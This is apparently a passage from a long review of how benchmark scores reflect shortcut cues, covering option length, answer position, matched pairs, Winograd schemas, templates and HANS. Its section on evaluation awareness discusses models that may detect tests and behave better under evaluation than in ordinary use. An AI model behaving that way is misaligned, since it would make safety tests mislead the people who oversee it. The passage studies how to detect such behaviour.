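The cloze format has its own weakness, the penalty for rare words mentioned earlier. But other results from the same project also suggest that multiple-choice scores partly reflect skill at the format. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology texts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to be wrong. They expected this to lower the scores further, but the scores often went up. False statements shouldn't teach true ones, and the researchers suspect that the biology-themed text made the models better at exploiting heuristics in the test. They didn't test that explanation directly.

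Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, shuffled the answer options to find the questions to which a small Google model, gemma-2b-it, really knew the answers. The model scored 44.0% on WMDP-Bio with the options in their ordinary order, but it got only 13.5% of the questions right in all 24 possible orders. This standard is strict, since a model with a 90% chance of being right in each order, independently of the others, would pass it only 8% of the time. Shuffling also doesn't remove the length cue, because the longest option is still the longest in any position. A program that always picked the longest option would be right in all 24 orders on 46% of the questions.

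These teams now score models on different parts of WMDP-Bio. For example, Sondej and Yang (2025) used 144 hand-picked biology questions in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. A WMDP-Bio score therefore means little unless the researchers state which questions they used and in what format.

### Changing a cue and watching the score

The longest option is often correct, but that does not show whether models choose options for their length. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress Testing Generalization* using MMLU, a large exam with questions from 57 subjects. They had GPT-4o write longer versions of all four options of each question, with instructions not to hint at the answer. For example, "Paris" became "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine." They then gave models the original questions with only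 the right option lengthened in one condition and only a wrong option lengthened in another.

| Model | Original | Right option longer | One wrong option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4% | 94.1% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8% | 93.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% |

The question was the same each time, so a model that ignored the form of the options would have scored the same in every column. The smallest model's score varied by more than 50 points. GPT-4o's varied by only about six, but lengthening the right option still removed almost a third of its errors (4.5 of 14.8 points). On ARC, where GPT-4o made few errors to begin with, its scores ranged only from 95.5% to 97.1%.

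The experiment shows that models respond to the form of the options, but length may not be the whole reason. Lengthening one option also makes it the odd one out. Zhao and colleagues found that when they lengthened all three wrong options instead, models tended to choose the right one, which was now the shortest. A preference for long options would have the opposite effect, so the result fits better with models favoring whichever option stands out.

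Another possible problem is that the prompt gave GPT-4o the correct answer along with the question. Although the prompt told it not to give hints, GPT-4o might have described the right option a little more aptly than the wrong ones. The researchers checked 100 rewritten questions by hand and found a problem in only one, but a slight difference in tone would be hard to spot that way. Such a difference might help explain why, for Llama 3.1 8B, the longest versions of the right option raised the score from 65.5% to 84.0%, while equally long versions of a wrong option lowered it only to 61.6%.

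The experiment also doesn't measure how much length inflates ordinary MMLU scores, which depends on how often the right option already stands out in the original questions. For the same reason, the 46% on WMDP-Bio can't simply be combined with the swings on MMLU, since the first shows a cue in the items and the second shows a weakness in the models.

Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new questions about the same misconceptions as TruthfulQA, but with the usual answer style reversed. The false answers opened with a negation, hedged and ran longer, while the true ones were bare positive statements. They also made 131 factual questions with answers in a natural style. They used each of nine small language models to turn the answers into vectors, then trained a classifier on the TruthfulQA answers to tell true from false.

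On the naturally written questions, the nine classifiers scored between 53% and 68%. On the reversed ones, five of the nine scored below 50%, and the one based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 27%, so it chose the false answer almost three times out of four. (The six-feature classifier scored 0%, as expected, because the researchers wrote the questions to defeat it.) These classifiers had evidently learned from TruthfulQA to identify true answers by their style. This is a serious concern for anyone who trains a lie detector on the benchmark. It is weaker evidence that a chatbot taking the test relies on style, because the chatbot hasn't been trained to tell TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones.

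### Scoring 95% on nonsense

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tested models on questions with no meaningful content. Their test, NonsenseQA, has 1,000 questions of five to twenty random words. Each question has four options, also made of random words, and the researchers picked one at random to be "correct". A model should therefore score 25%, but under some conditions several models scored above 95%.

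The explanation is in the prompt, which began, as is common in benchmarks, with five other nonsense questions and their answers as worked examples. The researchers always put the correct option in the same place, for example C, in both the examples and the test questions. A model could then follow this pattern and choose C again. According to the lay summary of *ABCD*, models picked up on which letter tended to be correct in the examples, which position the correct option was in, and the natural order of the letters A to D.

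Averages over the four positions varied widely among the 13 open models, which had between 8 and 32 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b averaged 95.4%, and its written reasoning explicitly mentioned the answers in the examples. Qwen3-8B averaged 66.7% without mentioning them. Google's Gemma-3-27B averaged 44.4%, and no model averaged below 40%.

Nowak and colleagues write that every model scored around 25% when the correct options were in random places. Their detailed table lists much higher scores, up to 99.4%, in the column for the original order. But the table's averages work out as if it covered only four runs, one for each fixed position, so that column is probably mislabeled. The 25% figure is also the only plausible one, because no strategy can reliably beat chance when both the words and the positions are random.

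To weaken the pattern, the researchers replaced the letters with identical dashes and told the model to write out its chosen option in full. A small program matched the reply to the closest option. Most models' scores fell to between 27% and 39%. GPT-OSS-20b still averaged 54%, so it could follow the pattern even without letters. Having to write out the option reduced the scores more than removing the letters did.

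C is a reasonable guess when five sample questions all have the answer C and the next question makes no sense. It is more worrying that models also use the pattern when the questions do make sense. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano scored 63.9% with the options in their original order and up to 94.4% with the correct option in a fixed place. Qwen3-14B started higher and gained less, rising from 84.2% to 88.3%.

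On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, many models instead did best with the options in their original order and lost points when the researchers moved the correct option. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 58.5% in the original order and as low as 35.8% in another. Nowak and colleagues interpret this as reliance on position. Contamination could produce the same pattern, since a model trained on the questions would have seen them in their original order.

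Few benchmark makers would put every correct answer at C, so NonsenseQA shows how models respond to a pattern but doesn't measure how much patterns inflate real scores. Stronger models may still use such cues, even though GPT-4o resisted the length cue better than small models did. The two models with the highest averages on the nonsense questions, GPT-OSS-20b and Nemotron-Cascade-8B, are both trained to reason at length before answering, which may help them spot patterns in the examples.

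### Comparing items with and without a cue

Some researchers keep the test unchanged and look for signs that a model uses its cues. Like Gururangan and colleagues with SNLI, they sort the items by whether a cue points to the right answer and compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. In the dog-and-cat quiz, the "not" rule gives the right answer for 80 statements and the wrong one for 20. A model that solved half of each group and used the rule for the rest would get all 80 right, but only 10 of the 20. A model that judged every statement by the story should do about equally well on both groups.

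Pacchiardi and colleagues studied 19 benchmarks and 44 language models in 2024, though not every model was tested on every benchmark. For each benchmark, they trained classifiers to predict the right answer from simple features of the text, chiefly single words and pairs of words. The best classifier did well on some benchmarks but no better than chance on others. They then compared the language models' performance on items the classifier got right with their performance on items it got wrong.

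On benchmarks where the classifier did well, models often scored higher on the items it had predicted correctly. But some models showed no such gap on benchmarks full of word cues, and others showed a large gap on benchmarks where the classifier did poorly. The researchers call their findings inconclusive. They also found that models scored about as well on benchmarks the classifier could predict as on those it couldn't. This is evidence against heavy use of the cues, because a widely used shortcut should make the predictable benchmarks easier.

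Even a clear gap would be ambiguous, because the exceptions to a cue may be harder for other reasons. One exception in the quiz is the true statement "The cat is not in the kitchen." To confirm it, a reader has to find out where the cat is and compare that place with the kitchen. Even a reader who ignores the cue might well make more mistakes on it than on "The cat is on the windowsill."

*BenchMarker* has GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer each item from the options alone, takes the majority vote as the answer, and then has models guess the question. An item counts as a shortcut only if the answer is correct and a judge model finds that the guess doesn't match the real question. For the other items answered correctly, *BenchMarker* assumes the models reconstructed the question. In TruthfulQA, the models could answer 83% of the sampled items from the options alone, but only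 6% counted as shortcuts. The share of shortcuts was 31% in HellaSwag and 12% in MMLU.

The true share is probably higher than 6%, though it would have to be much higher to come near 83%. The judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of the items they checked, so it may have missed some shortcuts. A model could also choose an answer by its style and only afterwards think of a question that fits, which would hide the shortcut. The same audit found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online, so models may have recovered some questions from memory, which could also hide one.

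Models also perform differently on the two kinds of items when they see them in full. Gupta and colleagues had found that removing every item that models can answer from the options alone lowers accuracy, and the *BenchMarker* audit reproduced this. But items with real shortcuts did not inflate scores in the audit. Ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere averaged 77% both on those items and on the rest. On TruthfulQA, they averaged 60% on the shortcut items and 78% on the rest. Removing all the shortcut items did not change the ranking of the ten models, while removing items with two or more writing errors, such as unclear wording, moved some models by up to two places.

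The items that models answer by reconstructing the question are probably the ones on topics they know well, so removing them makes a benchmark harder. A model that uses incidental stylistic cues to pick the right option when it sees only the options seems to rely on the question once it can read it.

The strongest of these ten models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, date from 2025. Whether the finding holds for the strongest models of late 2026 depends partly on how hard the benchmark is, because a cue can help only with items that a model would otherwise miss. If a model solves a share $s$ of the dog-and-cat quiz and uses the "not" rule for the rest, it gets 80% of the rest right, where guessing would get 50%. The rule therefore adds $0.3(1-s)$ to its score, which is 15 points for a model that solves half the items and 1.5 points for one that solves 95%. Similar arithmetic may explain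 why GPT-4o gained so little from longer options on ARC.

Cues may still matter on difficult benchmarks. SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, was the hardest of the twelve benchmarks in the audit, and the ten models averaged less than 50% on it. It was also the only one where they did clearly better on items with shortcuts, 53% against 47%. A six-point gap on one benchmark is weak evidence, but difficult tests like this are the ones that still separate strong models.

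## How do matched pairs and crossed designs cancel a cue?

Designers can remove the cues they know about, but a test set may contain others. For example, the six features that Namjoo and colleagues counted captured the length cue in HaluEval QA but missed most of the cues in SNLI. A matched pair is two items that differ in one small respect and have opposite answers, and it also works against unnoticed cues.

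Suppose a solver relies only on a cue that both items in a pair contain. The solver can't tell the two apart, so it gives them the same answer. Because the right answers are opposite, it gets exactly one right. Its accuracy on a test set of such pairs is therefore 50%, whatever the cue is.

Pair scoring gives credit only when a solver gets every item in a pair or group right. The solver that relies on the cue scores 0, and a coin-flipper scores 25% (1/2 × 1/2). A less consistent solver that answers "true" with probability $q$ whenever it sees the cue gets the true item right with probability $q$ and the false one with probability $1-q$. Its average accuracy is still 50%, and its pair score is $q(1-q)$, which is never more than 25%.

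The two scores together also reveal what kind of mistakes a solver makes. Say that a solver splits a pair when it gets one item right and the other wrong. If it gets both right in a share $b$ of the pairs and splits a share $x$, its accuracy is $b + x/2$ and its pair score is $b$. Therefore

$$x = 2 \times (\text{accuracy} - \text{pair score})$$

The solver that relies on a shared cue splits every pair, the coin-flipper splits half of them, and a perfect solver splits none.

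In the dog-and-cat quiz, the designer could pair each statement with two stories. "The dog is not in the kitchen" is false if the dog sleeps in the kitchen and true if it sleeps in the garden. The word "not" now goes with "true" as often as with "false", so the accuracy of the program that relied on it drops from 80% to 50%.

### Four items about a dog and a cat

A crossed design contains every combination of two factors, so that neither predicts the other. The smallest version for the quiz uses two sentences, each of which serves as a passage and as a statement about the passage:

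| Passage | Statement: "The dog chased the cat" | Statement: "The cat chased the dog" |
|---|---|---|
| "The dog chased the cat" | True | False |
| "The cat chased the dog" | False | True |

A solver that sees only the passage gives the same answer across a row, and each row has one true and one false item, so it scores 50%. A solver that sees only the statement gives the same answer down a column and also scores 50%. Knowing that dogs chase cats more often than cats chase dogs doesn't help it. A bag-of-words solver, which ignores word order, sees the same words in all four items, so it has to give them all the same answer and gets two right.

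How the designer groups the items for scoring matters. A passage-only solver might answer "true" to everything about the first passage and "false" to everything about the second. It splits both rows, but it gets both items in the first column right. With pairs that share a statement, it would score 50%, which is better than a coin-flipper. The pairs have to share the feature that the designer wants to guard against. Giving credit only for all four items avoids the problem, since each of the three solvers then scores 0 and a coin-flipper scores 1/16, or about 6%. (A program that only checks whether the two sentences are identical would still get all four right.)

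### Winograd schemas

The best-known matched pairs in AI go back to an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the word "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. Around 2010 Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such twin sentences, which he called Winograd schemas, as an alternative to the Turing test. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", whose twin ends in "small". The solver has to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase.

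Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain the purpose of the pairs in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. A solver that always chose the noun closest to the pronoun would answer "suitcase" for both trophy sentences, which is right for "small" and wrong for "large". Any other rule that ignores the changed word would also give the same answer to both sentences and get only one right. The challenge was to use one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a solver with such a rule would have a 50% chance on each item.

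Matched pairs don't cancel a clue in the changed word itself, because the twins don't share that word. Levesque therefore ruled out pairs with sentences like "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant. He also ruled out a pair in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because it was going so "fast" or "slow", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. A solver could get both twins right from these associations, and pair scoring would give it full credit.

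These conditions made schemas hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, produced about three an hour. Both sentences must sound natural, and English restricts what a pronoun can refer to in ways that have little to do with common sense. One abandoned attempt said that Tom's books are full of mistakes, and that some of them are quite "foolish" or "worthless". "Foolish mistake" is much more common than "foolish book", and Davis and his colleagues found no way around that. The collection never reached 300 sentences. Despite this care, other researchers later judged that word associations were enough to solve 37 of 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the narrator has to get "it" repaired or removed. People often talk about repairing roofs, but not trees.

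In a 2016 competition, the best of six systems scored 58% on pronoun problems that did not come in matched pairs. By late 2019, a language model had reached 90.1% on the Winograd sentences.

### What pair scores add

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, asked how much of that progress was real. They took RoBERTa-large, then the best model for this purpose, and trained it on WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar sentences that crowd workers wrote and an algorithm then filtered. They scored it sentence by sentence and pair by pair. They also tested it on sentences with the two nouns deleted ("doesn't fit into because it is too large") and on only the part with the pronoun ("because it is too large"). In both cases, the model still had the two nouns to choose between.

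| Test | What the model saw | Accuracy | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | Whole sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Winograd | Nouns deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| Winograd | Pronoun part only | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| WinoGrande | Whole sentence | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| WinoGrande | Nouns deleted | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| WinoGrande | Pronoun part only | 53.1% | 22.3% |
| Coin-flipper | | 50% | 25% |

The damaged sentences are partial-input probes, so a score above chance on them suggests that they contain cues. The Winograd sentences contain more cues than those in WinoGrande, even though experts wrote them. The trophy schema was among those the model solved in both damaged forms. Elazar and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized it, because it is widely quoted.

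Much of the drop from 89.7% accuracy to a 79.4% pair score is automatic, rather than the removal of undeserved credit. A pair score can't be higher than the accuracy, and a model that made mistakes at random on 10% of sentences would get both twins right in about 81% of pairs. By the formula above, the model split 21% of the Winograd pairs, or 28 of 136. Random mistakes would have split about 25, a difference too small to mean anything.

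On WinoGrande, the model got both twins right in 166 pairs, only one right in 74, and both wrong in 44. Random mistakes at the same accuracy would have split about 116 pairs, and a model that ignored the changed word would have split even more. This model split fewer, so its answer usually changed with the word, though sometimes in the wrong direction.

Models that had not been trained on such sentences behaved very differently. Elazar and colleagues tested them by replacing the pronoun with the right noun and having the model choose the word that differs between the twins, so that it completed "the trophy is too" with "large" or "small". RoBERTa-large scored 54.9% on WinoGrande in this format, slightly better than guessing, but its pair score was 12.5%. It usually chose the same word whichever noun came before it, and so got exactly one twin right in 85% of pairs. This pattern is closer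 to a fixed preference for one of the words, which a matched pair should expose, than to the random performance that Elazar and colleagues describe. On the Winograd sentences some of these models did better, with a pair score of 57.6% for the strongest, but there the cues could have helped.

Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that pair scoring doesn't remove cues, and that a model can still get credit if each twin has its own cue. Pair scoring doesn't stop memorization either. *WinoWhat* (2025) reworded WinoGrande's sentences and found that models did worse on the new versions. The drop was largest for the original Winograd sentences, which are in the models' training data, but it also occurred on WinoGrande's test set, which the models weren't trained on.

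Kocijan and colleagues consider the original challenge largely beaten, and conclude that solving schemas was never a good substitute for testing common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in a 2011 email to Davis that people would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. WinoGrande is still used as research data. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 models' answers to 1,267 of its items to find out what makes an item difficult. The strongest factor they report was a causal chain with an unstated middle step.

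### Crossing contexts with statements

A Winograd schema changes one word in one sentence. EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge) pairs each of two contexts with each of two statements, which gives four items. For example, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in one context and right in the other. One statement says that the piano is right of Ali and the other that it is left of Ali, so each fits only one context.

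*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) scores a language model on such an item using the probability the model gives each statement after each context. The model gets half a point if the first statement is more likely after the first context than after the second, and another half if the reverse holds for the second statement. Each comparison uses the same statement twice. If pianos were more often on the left in the model's training data, the left-hand statement would be more likely after both contexts, which wouldn't raise the score. A model that gives both statements a higher probability after the first context gets half a point.

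EWoK has 4,374 items in 11 domains, from social relations to the properties of materials. The best of 20 openly available models scored 80%, and people scored 95%. Models did best on social interactions (86% on average) and worst on spatial relations (62%), where people scored 96%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores can't be used to judge current models. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) still uses EWoK as one of its tests for tracking models during training.

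Ivanova and colleagues also tried a bag-of-words program. It turned each word into a vector, added up the vectors, and chose the context whose total was closer to the statement's. It scored 39%, worse than guessing, probably because many EWoK items only swap two names or objects, as in "the crate occupies more space than the ball" and its reverse. The two contexts then have the same total, and ties apparently received no credit.

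Wording can still affect a model's answers after a cue is cancelled. The language models did worse on longer items and tended to do well where the bag-of-words program did well. People's scores depended weakly or not at all on these features. Under this design, a preference for certain words can't score above 50% by itself, but it can still interfere with a model's use of its knowledge.

Half points also hide when a model gives every combination the same rating, which pair scoring would show. Many models did this when Ivanova and colleagues asked them to rate each combination's plausibility from 1 to 5. A tie counted as half a point, so these models scored about 50%. Without credit for ties, Llama 3 70B, the best model on this task, scored 59%, and the smaller MPT-7B scored 2%.

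*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) uses crossing to test whether models understand what a grammatical pattern conveys. "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that helping Emma is harder, although no single word carries that meaning. CxMP covers nine such patterns with about 43,000 pairs. In one example, Gianna leaves Nancy with a receipt, and the model compares "The one who provided the receipt is Gianna" with the same sentence ending in "Nancy". Another question is about who received the receipt, and a second version of the story switches the two names.

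A model that always picks the first name in the story scores 50%, because it gets every "provided" question right and every "received" question wrong. A model that always picks "Gianna" also scores 50%, because it gets each question right for one version of the story and wrong for the other.

Oba and Sugawara measured how much scores differed between the two versions of the story and between the two questions, using OLMo-2 7B and 13B at different points in training. The gap started small, grew and then shrank. They think the models first guessed, then picked up simple rules such as choosing the first noun, and finally learned to use the whole sentence. Accuracy alone would have hidden the middle stage, because a model that uses such a rule scores the same as one that guesses.

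GPT-5 solved most of the patterns, but open models with 70 billion parameters still failed on some, and the smallest models were near chance. People's majority vote matched the intended answer on 96.7% of the 896 items they checked, but on only 67.9% of the items for one pattern. That pattern depends on the difference between "she kicked the ball" and "she kicked at the ball", which leaves open whether she hit it. Many readers evidently don't draw that distinction reliably.

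Some patterns are hard to cross. "He pushed his way into the room" has no two people to switch, so the model has to choose between "He did so while moving" and "He did so while staying". A model that always rates "moving" as more likely could pass without understanding the pattern. This may be why scores on this pattern fluctuated as model size increased instead of rising steadily.

### Measuring one word in four sentences

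In EWoK and CxMP, the model judges whole statements. Linguists often ask narrower questions, such as how a model reacts to a particular word. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) presents 34 test suites for English grammar, most of which cross two factors. The suites measure a word's surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that word in its context. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3, and less likely words have higher surprisal.

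One suite uses a sentence that trips up human readers: "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home." Readers first take "kicked" to mean that the child kicked something, and then stumble at "found". They should have no such trouble if the sentence has "forgotten" instead, because "the child forgotten" can't mean that the child forgot something. Adding "who was" before the verb also prevents the misreading. Crossing the two changes gives four sentences, and "found" might have these surprisals (the numbers are invented):

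| | "kicked" | "forgotten" |
|---|---|---|
| Without "who was" | 12 | 7 |
| With "who was" | 6 | 5 |

To pass, a model has to meet three conditions. Without "who was", "found" must be less surprising after "forgotten" than after "kicked" (7 against 12). After "kicked", "found" must be less surprising with "who was" than without it (6 against 12). The gap between the two verbs must be smaller with "who was" (1) than without it (5). The critical word is the same in all four sentences, so its overall frequency cancels out.

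The third condition controls for a less obvious confound. Texts about forgotten children may often mention that someone found them, so "found" might be less surprising after "forgotten" regardless of grammar. But that association would remain with "who was" and produce about the same gap in both rows. Only a model sensitive to the misreading should show a larger gap in the first row.

A model that looks back only a few words cannot meet these conditions. Hu and colleagues tested one, a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. The four words before "found" are "kicked in the chaos" whether or not the sentence contains "who was", so the surprisals in the two rows are equal and the second and third conditions fail. Guessing passes about 25% of items across the suites. The 5-gram model never did appreciably better, even though it became much better at predicting ordinary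 text as its training data grew from 1 million to 42 million words and word fragments. The best neural model, GPT-2-XL, scored more than twice as high as the worst. BLiMP, a larger set of sentence pairs from the same year, compares the probabilities of whole sentences instead.

### Making the options alike

The argument for pairs also applies to multiple choice. A designer could write four stories that put the cat in different places (the kitchen, the windowsill, the garden and the stairs) and use those four places as the options for every story. A solver that sees only the options would choose the same one every time and get exactly one in four right. But most multiple-choice items have their own options, and the writers can only try to make those options look alike.

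Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, spell out rules for this. Their benchmark tests whether models know the facts about English and Kiswahili that early-grade reading teachers need. A language model drafts the questions under instructions that include the following:

- The options are within about 15 characters of each other, and the correct one is not the longest.
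- Hedges such as "typically", technical terms and explanations in brackets do not appear on the correct option alone.
- All options have the same grammatical form, and none contains another.
- "Always", "never" and "only" do not appear in wrong options alone.
- Each wrong option is a mistake that a learner or speaker might really make, and there is no "all of the above".

Finally, the model has to look at the options without the question and rewrite the item if the answer is still recognizable. A second prompt has a model check each item against the rules, and human experts review the items the researchers select. The researchers then check that the correct answers are evenly spread over A, B, C and D.

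One of their sample items asks how many consonant sounds the letters "dh" stand for in the Kiswahili word "fedha". The options are "one single sound", "three separate sounds", "two separate sounds" and "no sound at all", and the first is correct. Their lengths differ by at most six characters. But the length rule leaks information about the answer, as MedQA-MM's method of fixing items does, because a solver can use the rule to discard the longest option, "three separate sounds". A better rule would let the correct option be the longest in a quarter of the items.

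Rules like these work only against the cues they mention, and only if the model follows them. The rules forbid questions that give away the answer, and the automatic check covers this, but the experts still had to drop some Kiswahili items for that reason.

### Does a model notice the test or the format?

Crossing is also useful in studies of a model's internal activations. Some AI safety researchers worry about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, because a model that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use would make safety tests misleading. To look for this ability, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to distinguish test prompts from ordinary requests. Probes do this very well, but they could succeed by detecting the format. Test prompts usually look like benchmark items, with a formal question and lettered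 options, while ordinary requests look like chat.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed format with purpose:

| Format | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Users' requests, rewritten as benchmark items |
| Free-form | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations | Users' requests as they wrote them |

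The requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The language model DeepSeek-V3 sorted them by the kind of reasoning they required and rewrote the suitable ones, for example as four-option questions.

Length was a confound because the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the original requests 113. Devbunova divided the lengths of the benchmark questions into 30 bands and drew the same number of requests from each band. This left 1,076 prompts of each kind with similar lengths. She also removed answers that DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes filled in when it rewrote a request.

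She then trained two kinds of probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. The standard probe saw only the benchmark questions and the original requests, as in earlier work. The other saw all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of each kind that the probes classified as "evaluation":

| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Original requests | Rewritten requests |
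|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Crossed | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct answer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The standard probe correctly classifies nearly all prompts of the two kinds it trained on and misclassifies nearly all of the other two kinds. Its accuracy averages 51% over the four kinds, which is what the pair argument predicts for a solver that uses only the format. The crossed probe averages 98%. Devbunova's results were similar in the other layers tested.

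She also ruled out tone as an explanation. The standard probe almost never classified requests as evaluation when DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten them in a formal, academic tone but not as benchmark items, so it was evidently reacting to the layout. Removing the filled-in answers raised the share of rewritten multiple-choice requests that the probe classified as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%.

The standard probe's result strongly suggests that high accuracy on the usual data is weak evidence of evaluation awareness. It is less clear that the 94.5% figure reflects an error, because a request that DeepSeek-V3 has turned into a four-option question does look like a test item, and a person might well take it for one. The label "ordinary use" describes where the text came from, which may no longer be apparent from the text itself.

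This makes the success of the crossed probe harder to interpret. Both kinds of "ordinary use" prompt came from ShareGPT, and neither kind of "evaluation" prompt did. The design separated purpose from format but not from source, so the probe could have learned what ShareGPT users tend to ask about. Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same sources, which wouldn't reveal whether it had. Length could also have helped the probe, because she matched it only for the original requests and the benchmark questions, and the MuTual lines are shorter. Those lines are also an odd example of evaluation, since they open a dialogue but omit the question about it.

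Devbunova also gave both probes 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Both probes classified every prompt as ordinary use. She concludes that such probes shouldn't serve as general safety monitors. The result also suggests that the crossed probe had learned something narrower than whether a prompt is a test.

Devbunova notes that she used only one model and only linear probes, which can't detect more complicated patterns in the activations, and that some of the data are stand-ins. She doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites her experiment as showing that paired training recovers a genuine signal of context, but the experiment can't establish that while source and purpose vary together.

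Using the same tasks in both settings avoids part of this problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) starts from records of the UK AI Security Institute's own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The researchers summarize the tasks in those records and rerun them in their testing environment. Comparing the records with the reruns shows the effect of the environment, and comparing the reruns with purpose-built tests shows the effect of the task. The design doesn't include purpose-built tests in a real working environment, so it can't show whether the effect of the task depends on the environment.

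## What do templates and invented words control?

A matched pair holds the wording of two items fixed, and a template can do the same for thousands of items. A template is a sentence or problem with slots that a program fills with different names, words or numbers. In a dog-and-cat quiz built from "The [animal] is in the [place]", the statements all have the same grammar and nearly the same length, and none contains "not". Whether a statement is true depends only on the words in the slots.

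Those words can still help a solver that ignores the story. Anyone who knows cats would guess that "The cat is in the bath" is false. Invented words remove this help. Suppose that in a story the wug sleeps in the dask and the blick sleeps in the florp, and the question is where the blick is. Nobody has expectations about blicks, so the answer has to come from the story.

Models often score lower on tests built from templates or invented words, and researchers have taken the drop as a sign that the models don't really reason. In several cases, later checks found other causes for part of the drop.

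### HANS and its three heuristics

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used templates to find out whether models for natural language inference had learned crude rules about sentence structure. Their dataset, HANS, targets three heuristics for deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis:

| Heuristic | The solver assumes that a premise entails... | Example where this is wrong |
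|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" |

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap. All three work well on MultiNLI, the dataset McCoy and colleagues used to train their models. Its training set has 2,158 examples that support lexical overlap and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation and still use lexical overlap for the rest.

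For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 items from each template, so a solver that uses the heuristic scores exactly 50%. They also chose nouns and verbs that go together in any combination, because a solver given "The student read the book" could reject "The book read the student" just because it is absurd.

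Four models, including BERT, a Google language model that was then among the best, did well on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the heuristic gave the correct answer, but mostly scored below 10% when it gave the wrong one. BERT scored 0% on items that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS and did about equally well on the two halves (75% and 77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

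When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like items to the training data, enlarging it by about 8%, most of the models did very well on HANS. But each HANS template has only one correct label, so a model that trains on the templates can pass by recognizing them. To check for this, the researchers left some kinds of item out of the added data. BERT then saw many passive sentences that did not entail the hypothesis and none that did. It scored 0% on the ones that did, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor", which entails "The actor advised the lawyer". It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another. A template keeps the wording from giving the answer away only if different slot fillers lead to different answers, as in the quiz about animals and places.

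### Measuring reliance on a heuristic

In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) compute a score from the two halves of HANS by subtracting a model's accuracy on the items where the heuristic misleads from its accuracy on the items where it works.

Suppose a model solves a share $s$ of the items, uses the heuristic on a share $h$, and guesses on the remaining share $g$, getting half of those right. Its accuracy is $s + h + g/2$ where the heuristic works and $s + g/2$ where it misleads. The difference, $h$, measures how often the model uses the heuristic. This holds only if the two halves are equally hard and the guesses don't favor either answer.

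Their results for lexical overlap include the following:

| Model | Passes through the training data | Heuristic works | Heuristic misleads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 7.2 |

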